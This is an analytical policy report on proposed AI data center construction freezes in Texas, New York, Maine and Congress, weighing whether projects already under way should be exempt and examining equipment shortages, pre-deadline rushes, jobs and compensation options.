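Shortages of power equipment are a more immediate limit. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports Sightline's finding that 26% of the data center projects planned for 2025 were delayed and that developers quietly changed the target dates of another 10%. Sightline probably undercounted construction for 2026, but its 2025 figures are more useful because they cover delays that had already happened.

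Transformers are among the scarcest items. Zhou reports that delivery took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) from order to delivery in a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

A developer who ordered one in early December 2026 would receive it around May 2029, after exempt capacity had probably run out. If the building could not open before then anyway, a freeze would not affect capacity at that site until mid-2029. But many developers order transformers and turbines before they have a customer, so a building's equipment may arrive much sooner than the date of its first foundation suggests.

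Chips could also become the tighter limit. Vermillion told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa paused only projects without permits, people should worry more about getting enough chips for Texas data centers. If chip production fell short, some exempt buildings would stand partly empty, and exempt power would last longer than the formula indicates. A freeze could ease the same shortages for exempt projects, because developers of halted buildings could move their unused chips and transformers to exempt campuses or sell them to companies still allowed to build.

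## Do developers rush to start before a freeze?

Developers tend to rush to start when they know the cut-off date in advance and the qualifying step is cheap. New York apartment builders and wind farm developers have done so on a large scale. Texas data center developers may be rushing now, because the state is issuing permits again and Governor-elect Hinojosa, who has promised a new pause, takes office on January 19.

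### Apartments and wind farms

New York City's 421-a program exempted new apartment buildings from much of their property tax, often for decades, if construction began before the program lapsed. In 2015 developers expected it to lapse in June and then, after a short extension, at the end of the year. The Census Bureau counted permits for about 20,000 homes in the city in 2014, more than 56,000 in 2015 and about 16,000 in 2016. Builders took years to work through the surge, finishing roughly 20,000 to 30,000 homes a year for the rest of the decade.

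A later version of the program closed to new projects on June 15, 2022. To qualify, builders had to start the initial footings and foundations by that date and finish the building within four years. Developers again hurried to file plans and pour foundations. They then warned that many buildings would miss the completion deadline, and in 2024 the legislature extended it to 2031.

A developer who missed the 421-a deadline lost a tax break but could still build. Missing a freeze's cut-off is worse, so the incentive to start early should be stronger. But apartment buildings are much easier to start than data centers, since they don't need a substation or a gas plant.

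The federal tax credit for wind power shows how much it matters which step a project must reach by the deadline. Turbines had to be running by the end of 2012 to earn the credit, so developers installed about 13 GW that year and only about 1 GW the next. Congress then renewed the credit for any project that began construction by the end of 2013. The American Wind Energy Association, the industry's trade group at the time, counted 10.9 GW of projects that started in the last three months of that year. Developers installed more than 13 GW over the next two years, so they probably finished most of the projects they had rushed to start.

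Wind and solar developers had a year's notice of the July 4, 2026 deadline to begin construction, and the IRS counts cheap steps, such as factory work on a transformer, as a start. NextEra Energy, the largest US wind and solar developer, told investors in July 2025 that it had already begun construction, for tax purposes, on enough projects to cover its plans through 2029. The size of the rush is hard to measure because the IRS doesn't publish a list of qualifying projects. If a data center freeze counted only on-site work, developers would find it harder to qualify years ahead.

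### Two freezes without a visible rush

In June 2022 New York's legislature passed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fueled power plants that supply cryptocurrency miners directly. Governor Hochul signed it that November. The law exempted applications filed before it took effect, so developers had more than five months to file one, at very little cost.

No surge of applications became public. The debate centered on two plants, in the Finger Lakes and North Tonawanda, whose owners had applied before the bill passed. Few old power plants were suitable for bitcoin mining, and the price of bitcoin fell from about $30,000 when the bill passed to about $16,000 when it was signed. Demand for AI data centers is much stronger, so this case is weak evidence of how their developers would behave.

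In January 2024 the Energy Department stopped deciding on new applications to export liquefied natural gas (LNG) to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States, and it gave no notice period. Construction continued at terminals that already had authorization, and two large projects in Louisiana and Texas produced their first LNG that December.

Developers also had approvals for roughly 22 billion cubic feet a day of export capacity that they had not started building, more than US terminals could export at the time. None of them made a final investment decision in 2024. The pause did not threaten existing approvals, so they had little reason to hurry, and most still needed long-term customers and loans. Data center developers with permits but no tenant are in a similar position, although a freeze on physical work would give them more reason to start.

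### What happened during the Texas pause

Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026), a republication of the article by Baddour, breaks down the 35 permitting actions that FracTracker and Public Citizen counted after September 21. TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator, fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 permits, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notice for three.

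Governor Abbott's office replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that TCEQ had approved none. That fairly describes the 17 engineering and public-notice actions, but it is hard to reconcile with the 11 stormwater approvals, one of which was for Crusoe's campus in Abilene.

TCEQ said its computer system approves stormwater notices automatically. A developer needs the coverage these notices provide before disturbing an acre or more of land, according to Marfa Public Radio's *TCEQ closes online permitting system, after watchdogs accuse agency* (2026). The agency said the notices do not authorize anyone to operate a data center. Public Citizen's Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee, replied that they give a developer legal authority to begin construction. Both statements are correct, but Guerra's matters more if a freeze exempts construction that has already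 begun.

After the report came out, TCEQ shut down its online application system and suspended at least 17 authorizations. FracTracker's Sam Law estimated that they covered 5.2 square miles, according to Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026). The seven emissions certifications stayed in place.

Construction sometimes continued after TCEQ suspended permits. The Houston Chronicle compared TCEQ records with satellite images of 14 projects and found that construction had progressed at at least six, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers relied on other permits, and others had no active permit. In Hall County, in the Panhandle, work on a $10 billion campus continued after the state told the developer that its permit was suspended. The operators say they complied with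 TCEQ's orders, and some say the agency gave them permission to continue.

The thirty-five actions in four weeks are good evidence of weak enforcement but not of a rush. They could be the normal volume of paperwork in a state with this many projects, and many of the developers had presumably planned the work long before the pause.

### The weeks before January 19

The evidence of a rush is better for the period since the pause ended. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that Abbott's office told TCEQ on November 13, ten days after he lost the election, that it could resume permitting. Using the state's air permit database, Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, found that the agency approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers within days of that notice. Another 38 permits were pending,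 and Thomas expected the state to approve 6 to 10 GW more before Hinojosa takes office.

Builders are hurrying to get approvals before January, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Law described "a bum rush of these permits" in ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*.

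Some of this is a backlog, because the state had issued no such permits for almost two months while its staff kept reviewing at least some applications. A burst of permits was therefore likely even if nobody hurried. Thomas based the 6 to 10 GW figure on each application's current stage and past approval times, so it is roughly what TCEQ would approve at its ordinary pace.

Individual projects give clearer signs of haste:

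- **SpaceX** began installing gas turbines at its campus near Brownsville before it had a permit, according to Thomas's satellite analysis. The permit it received in November allows 35 mobile turbines with about 750 MW of capacity.
- **Vantage** is now building all ten buildings at OpenAI's Shackelford campus at once, although its power supplier has a permit for less than half of the electricity they need. In the spring, satellite images had shown only about half of the campus under way. An exemption for each building with a foundation would now protect more of it.
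- **Nexus** is building a campus south of Dallas for Anthropic that will have no grid connection. Its one air permit allows about 490 MW, less than a third of the planned 1.6 GW. Thomas considers this project significantly riskier than Shackelford.

All three companies are short of computing capacity or have customers who are, so they might have built just as fast without an election. But they spent heavily before they had every permit, so other developers would probably spend a little to qualify for an exemption.

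Rystad Energy expects developers to rush to get stormwater coverage. Some now have reason to file before they need it, so that they can clear land before a new pause. Rystad estimates that early filing could cut the delayed capacity from about 3 GW to as little as 1.5 GW. About 1 GW would be late anyway, so in that case the pause itself would delay only 0.5 GW. Air permits are harder to rush because they usually take longer than the two months available. This matters in Texas, where about half of planned capacity is at sites that will generate some or all of their own power.

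Grid connections are even harder to get. The state utility regulator will not discuss ERCOT's audit until December 17, which leaves about a month for new approvals. By early November, developers had answered ERCOT's questions for 93% of 465 projects, according to The Texas Tribune. The preliminary answers suggest that many of the projects were not close to construction. For 63% of medium-sized projects, developers could not say whether they would supply their own power, and for 70%, they could not answer questions about effects on the community, ABC13 reported.

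The rush could also backfire. The investment bank TD Cowen expects Abbott's "lame duck permitting push" to increase pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. If she responds with a stricter pause, some developers may lose more than they gained by hurrying.

### What limits a rush

Finishing a data center before it has power can cost far more than starting one early. On Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), written by an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, estimates that each year of waiting for power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt of IT power once the hardware has been delivered, but under $1 million before construction. For a 150 MW building with its chips delivered, an idle year would cost $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion. A developer who fears a freeze will therefore want land, permits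 and perhaps foundations at many sites, but will be more careful about ordering chips.

Equipment shortages also limit how much developers can rush. Transformers take years to arrive. Gas turbines were already scarce in June 2025, when The Texas Tribune's *Developers propose more than 100 new gas power plants in Texas* (2025) reported supply delays and surging prices. At that time, 33 proposed gas projects in Texas had permits but had not broken ground, and only four were under construction.

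Thomas counts 24 GW of on-site gas plants with permits, of which about 3 GW is operating or under construction. The other 21 GW still needs a developer or a customer to go ahead. Three of the best-known Texas projects, Project Matador, GW Ranch and Data City, still have no customers (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*), so more permits would not help them much.

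Labor limits how many sites a developer can work on at once, especially in remote areas. Kern reports that average rent in Abilene, where the population is small compared with the construction workforce, rose nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month. Large contractors can also fail. The bankruptcy of the lead contractor at Golden Pass, an LNG terminal in Texas, delayed the project in 2024 even though the terminal had all its export approvals.

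Developers trying to start before a freeze may find it harder to borrow. In the days after the election, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell almost 19% and those of Sterling Infrastructure, a Texas construction company, fell 32%, according to Zeitlin. Lenders also want strong guarantees, and few developers have a guarantor like Google. Nexus obtained a $15 billion loan for its Anthropic campus with help from Google, which guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments.

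These limits matter less if the qualifying step is a foundation, since a developer can pour one without a turbine, a transformer or a tenant. Developers may have about 26 GW of approved capacity nationwide that they have not started building. If a freeze exempted each building with a foundation, and developers laid foundations for all of this capacity beforehand, exempt AI capacity would grow by about 16 GW, assuming 60% of the total was for AI. That would add a little under half a year of compute growth at recent rates. This estimate is high because some of those projects lack the money or customers to go further.

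### Stopping token starts

Lawmakers can backdate the cut-off, require continuous work or set a deadline for completion. Each addresses a different part of the problem.

Backdating the cut-off to the day lawmakers introduced the bill is the most effective way to prevent a last-minute rush, because developers can't go back and start construction before that date. Permit records and satellite images make it fairly easy to check what existed on a past date. In Texas, ERCOT's audit could help, since ERCOT asked developers to describe their projects by October 12, three weeks before the election.

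But backdating can exclude a lot of genuine construction. Suppose Congress exempted only buildings started before March 25, 2026, when Sanders introduced his bill. Cushman & Wakefield found that capacity under construction grew 48% between December and June, and Goldman Sachs expects about 18 GW to open this year. If growth continued at that pace until November, then after March 25 developers started about 33 GW of the 57 GW now under construction. If growth stopped in June, they started about 22 GW. These estimates are rough because they combine different firms' counts.

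A bill's introduction is also weak evidence that it will become law. On Energy counts 445 state bills on data centers and other large electricity users so far this year. If many of them had backdated cut-offs, lenders would have to worry about bills with almost no chance of passing. A later cut-off, such as the date of the first committee approval or first floor vote, would reduce this problem but give developers more time to rush to start construction.

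New York's pending bill, which the legislature passed in June, exempts construction that begins before the law takes effect, so a developer with a 30 MW project has had six months to start. Hochul's executive order left no such window because its cut-off was the day she signed it.

Continuous work requirements prevent a developer from pouring a foundation and leaving it for years. They are weak if a small crew can satisfy them, and they need regular inspections. The suspended permits in Texas show how difficult those inspections can be. A clearer rule would set deadlines for each building, such as a finished foundation in four months and a roof in twelve, and extend them by the length of any government stoppage.

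Completion deadlines also discourage token starts, and they are easier to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the building is operating. But political pressure can get them extended. The 421-a builders got five more years to finish, and the owners of nearly finished data centers, with billions of dollars at stake, would ask for the same.

The eight-building campus described earlier has 900 MW in buildings that are running or at least have foundations, and another 300 MW planned for two bare sites. If lawmakers announce the cut-off a few months ahead and exempt every building with a foundation, the developer can pour the two missing foundations and protect all 1,200 MW. Backdating the cut-off would limit the exemption to the original 900 MW. A continuous-work rule would let the developer keep all 1,200 MW only if it built steadily at every site. The developer could also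 finish all eight buildings within a two-year completion deadline if the power equipment arrived in time, but probably not within a one-year deadline.

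## Should work already begun be exempt?

Lawmakers want construction freezes mainly to slow AI development, to protect electricity customers and communities, and to allow time to write rules. Exempting work already begun most undermines the goal of slowing AI. It does little harm to rule-writing as long as the new rules also apply to the exempt buildings. Electricity customers are affected more by who pays for a building's power than by when its construction began.

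### Fairness to investors and host towns

A developer who had every permit and spent a billion dollars before anyone proposed a freeze has followed the rules, and stopping the project halfway wastes much of that money. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says companies need to know the government won't put unnecessary roadblocks in their way, especially when they make capital-intensive investments. If Congress stops half-built data centers, people who finance chip factories or power plants might reasonably wonder whether it will stop their projects too.

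This argument gives good reason to let a developer finish a building it has largely paid for, but little reason to exempt bare land just because the same company has started a building next door.

The best-known argument for an exemption concerns the town of Jay, Maine. In her letter vetoing the state's freeze, Governor Mills wrote that the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked her to exempt the data center at Jay's old paper mill. The project would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which she expected to prevent the harms that worried the legislature.

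But construction of the Jay project had not started, so an exemption for work already begun would not have covered it in April. Construction was due to begin in July, three months after the vote, according to Baxtel's *Maine set to become first state to freeze large data center construction*. The developer, Tony McDonald, told the Sun Journal that he had "the permits to start" but not "the permits to end". Mills was defending a town's right to choose a project, which calls instead for an exemption based on the host town's consent.

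Representative Sachs, the bill's sponsor, replied that protecting Jay could have serious consequences for Maine's grid and all its ratepayers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. The town would get the jobs and property tax, while customers elsewhere might share the cost of the electricity. The AI Now Institute makes the same point about whole utility regions. Sachs has the stronger argument if a project raises other people's bills. Mills believed the Jay project would not, and an exemption could have required the developer to prove that.

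### Construction jobs

About 700 union workers were already building OpenAI's Stargate campus in Michigan this summer, and thousands more were due to join them, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). A freeze on all physical work would send the workers already there home unless it exempted the campus.

The building trades depend heavily on this work. Union officials estimated in the Associated Press' *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) that data centers account for at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of the electricians' local in Washington, D.C. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its members to lobby against any bill that bans data center construction and for strong labor standards, according to Bloomberg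 Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said that even New York's pause on permits "kills good-paying union jobs", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

No building-trades union appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a freeze that let current projects finish. Such a freeze would probably not satisfy the unions, because an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years and the exempt buildings would be finished in about two. Many of the apprentices that unions are recruiting now would complete their training after that work had ended.

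Other unions weigh the jobs differently. National Nurses United has endorsed the Sanders bill, which contains no exemptions. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, which covers the county where the Michigan Stargate campus is being built, wants a moratorium on new large data centers. Its president, Ian Robinson, said in WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026) that most of its members work in other industries and pay the costs of data centers without getting the construction jobs. Because the federation's demand concerns new data centers, it seems compatible with finishing the campus.

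The jobs argument for an exemption is strongest when the freeze is open-ended. A one-year freeze mostly delays the work, although a laid-off electrician still has to pay rent that year. Most of the jobs Mills expected at Jay were temporary construction jobs. A town loses tax revenue for longer if the building never opens.

### Lawsuits and votes

Exempting projects already under way avoids lawsuits from the developers with the best legal claims. This matters a lot to a county. Developers' lawsuits have already led several jurisdictions to rescind or replace their moratoria, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Congress has less to fear from such lawsuits, since at worst it would probably have to pay compensation.

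An exemption can also win support. In Maine, it would have won Mills's signature, but Sachs and her colleagues refused to exempt an 82-megawatt project and got no freeze at all. In hindsight, refusing was a mistake, whichever goal they cared about most.

Congress is harder to persuade. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, won over few colleagues when he endorsed a national moratorium in June, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries distanced himself from the idea (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The think tank Brookings attributes much of the resistance to fear of losing the lead in AI to China (*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, 2026). An exemption would only postpone that problem. It might still win over a few members with a half-built campus in their district, and it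 would answer part of the complaint in the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* that a federal freeze overrides local governments' decisions to approve projects.

### What an exemption does to each goal

The sponsors of the federal bill want an immediate moratorium so that democracy has "a chance to catch up" with AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). If Congress exempted every campus where work had begun, US AI computing capacity could grow nearly fivefold before the power available to exempt sites ran out. The largest sites in the country would be among those exempted, and a freeze of a year or two might end before it slowed anything. This is a very strong objection to a broad exemption.

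Brookings argues that moratoria will not slow projects already being built. That is true of the state and local freezes, but the Sanders bill would stop those projects. Anyone who supports the bill to slow AI therefore has good reason to oppose a broad exemption.

A delayed freeze could still give Congress a deadline for passing AI safeguards, because the supply of new buildings would run out after about 2028. The deadline would hold only if the freeze had no fixed end date and Congress did not repeal it when it started to cause harm.

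An exemption matters less for slowing AI when a state imposes the freeze, because a state can hardly slow AI by itself. The Economist's Archie Hall, cited by Tom's Hardware, guesses that moratoria affect where companies build data centers more than whether they build them.

A freeze would protect ratepayers and communities less if it exempted projects already under way. A data center uses the same amount of power whether construction began before or after the freeze. Developers are building almost as much capacity as already operates, so exempting all of it would leave electricity customers facing most of the near-term growth in demand.

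Stopping a project can also cost ratepayers money. If the utility has already built a substation and power lines for a campus that never opens, other customers may have to cover whatever the developer's collateral does not. It can then be cheaper for everyone to let the developer finish and pay its bills. A sensible exemption meant to protect ratepayers would depend on who pays for the power, as the one in the rejected Maine amendment did. The Cato Institute doubts that data centers are to blame for higher rates and cites a study that linked them to lower rates. If that is right, ratepayers gain little from stopping half-built projects.

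Stopping a data center before it opens prevents most of the noise and water use that neighbors worry about, but it can leave them with an empty building that brings in little tax revenue.

Maine state senator Nicole Grohoski said her point was that the state lacked the right rules for data centers, not that they should never happen, according to News From The States' *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine legislature*. For lawmakers who share that view and want a freeze to give them time to write rules, exempting work already begun does little harm if the rules can apply to a building after it opens. That is usually possible for rules on electricity rates, water use and noise, but not for rules on where to build.

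In the U.S. Senate text, the Sanders bill's conditions on electricity bills, the environment, community approval, subsidies and union labor apply to data centers "built or upgraded after the termination of the moratorium". If Congress added an exemption for work already under way, buildings finished during the freeze would be subject to neither the freeze nor those conditions. Congress could fix this by extending the conditions to the exempted buildings, except for communities' power to reject a project, which makes little sense once the building is finished.

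### Which companies gain

An exemption for work under way rewards companies that have already started. Among the eleven large campuses described earlier, OpenAI would gain the most. It has about 0.8 GW of IT power running at Abilene and 5.9 GW still to come at five other Stargate sites. Exempting whole campuses would let it reach 6.7 GW at those six sites, roughly eight times what it would have there under a total halt. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI shares with Anthropic and Cursor, would grow only from 1.2 GW to 1.5 GW. OpenAI and its rivals also use other data centers, so these figures overstate the difference between the companies.

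Congress would also favor some companies over others if it refused the exemption. The freeze would then help whichever companies had the most computers running on the day it began, so SpaceXAI and Anthropic would gain on OpenAI and Meta.

Companies that have not started building lose whether or not the freeze exempts work already begun. Law4Startups, a newsletter for startup founders, warns that a moratorium would make computing capacity a scarce commodity controlled by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in Jacobin, similarly argues from the left that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop.

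An exemption is better than a total halt for a startup that rents its computers, because two more years of new buildings would hold prices down. It is worse for a company that wants to build its own campus, because established rivals keep growing while it cannot start. Lawmakers worried about this could cap the exempt capacity of any one company, though developers would then have an incentive to hide who controls a site.

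### Middle options

The eight-building campus from earlier shows how much money different exemptions would save. The developer has spent about $2.5 billion on its two roofed buildings and two foundations. The table leaves out chips, land and shared equipment such as the substation.

| Rule | Additional capacity that can open | Spending stranded in unfinished buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 0 MW | $2.5 billion |
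| Exempt roofed buildings | 300 MW | $0.4 billion |
| Exempt every building with a foundation | 600 MW | None |
| Exempt the whole campus | 900 MW | None |
| No exemption, but compensate the owner | 0 MW | None for the owner; taxpayers pay $2.5 billion |

Exempting only nearly finished buildings looks like the best compromise for people who mainly want to slow AI. On this campus, it saves more than 80% of the money at risk and still stops two thirds of the capacity not yet plugged in. Nationally, it would let AI computing grow at its recent rate for about ten months. Developers who have just poured foundations would bear the losses, along with their workers. Exempting the whole campus saves no more of the money spent on buildings than a foundation test does, so fairness to investors hardly justifies it unless the developer has also paid for a large shared substation or signed a power contract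 for all eight buildings.

**Compensating owners** lets a freeze take full effect at once without making investors bear the loss. Courts would seldom require compensation, so Congress would have to choose to pay it. AI data centers under construction have about 26 GW of IT power. If they are in the same mix of construction stages as the unfinished buildings on this campus, refunding what developers have spent would cost about $110 billion, before any lost profits. Voters who want a freeze because they distrust large technology companies would probably hate these payments. Compensating owners also doesn't help the electricians or the host town unless the law pays them too.

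Combining the two options would be much cheaper. If Congress exempted the nearly finished buildings and compensated owners only for the rest, the cost under the same assumptions would be around $18 billion, or more if many of the compensated buildings were well past their foundations. Congress would also need to limit compensation to money spent before a fixed date, or developers could keep building at taxpayers' expense.

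**Limiting a finished building's power** helps electricity customers more directly than it slows AI. A developer could complete a 150 MW building but draw only 75 MW until the new rules were ready. If chips keep improving by 40% a year, within about two years the half-powered building could do as much computing as a fully powered one does with today's chips. Meters make the limit easy to enforce, but the owner would have paid for cooling and electrical equipment that sat idle. San Francisco's 45-day moratorium has a milder limit, allowing repairs and maintenance as long as a data center does not grow in size or capacity, according to Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook?* (2026).

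**Limiting AI use** would let the owner open the building for storage or ordinary cloud services. This is closer to what the AI researchers quoted in the Sanders bill wanted, since their open letters called for limits on developing the most powerful systems and did not mention buildings. An inspector can't easily tell what a server is computing, so the law would do better to ban dense racks and liquid cooling. Even then, a cloud company could move its ordinary work into the new building and run AI in the space this freed elsewhere. Electricity customers would gain little, because a storage building can also draw a lot of power.

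**Time-limited exemptions** let developers finish only what they can finish soon. A two-year limit would still let about 7.2 GW open at the largest frontier campuses, so anyone trying to slow AI would want one year or less. But under a time limit, a developer can lose a nearly complete building because its transformer arrived late. The limit also has to be shorter than the freeze. Charlotte, North Carolina, considered a 150-day moratorium that would exempt anyone who had already filed full construction plans (Anderson 2026, *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*). A two-year limit on that exemption would have no effect, because the freeze would end long before the exemption expired.

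A freeze can **exempt named projects**, as Mills wanted for Jay and as Oklahoma City has done. In April, Oklahoma City's council exempted two data centers that were partway through zoning and permitting. A month later it added two more and allowed any data center under 75 MW, according to KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026). Councilman Camal Pennington was reassured that the exempt projects still had to go through normal reviews and public hearings. Councilwoman JoBeth Hamon said the list felt like favoritism, since the city already had a board that could grant exceptions.

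Listing the exempt projects by name makes clear exactly what the freeze spares, and it can win over a reluctant governor without weakening the freeze much. But it also gives every other developer a reason to lobby for a place on the list. That may be tolerable in a state with one or two large projects, but in Texas the exemptions could easily cover most of the construction the freeze was meant to stop.
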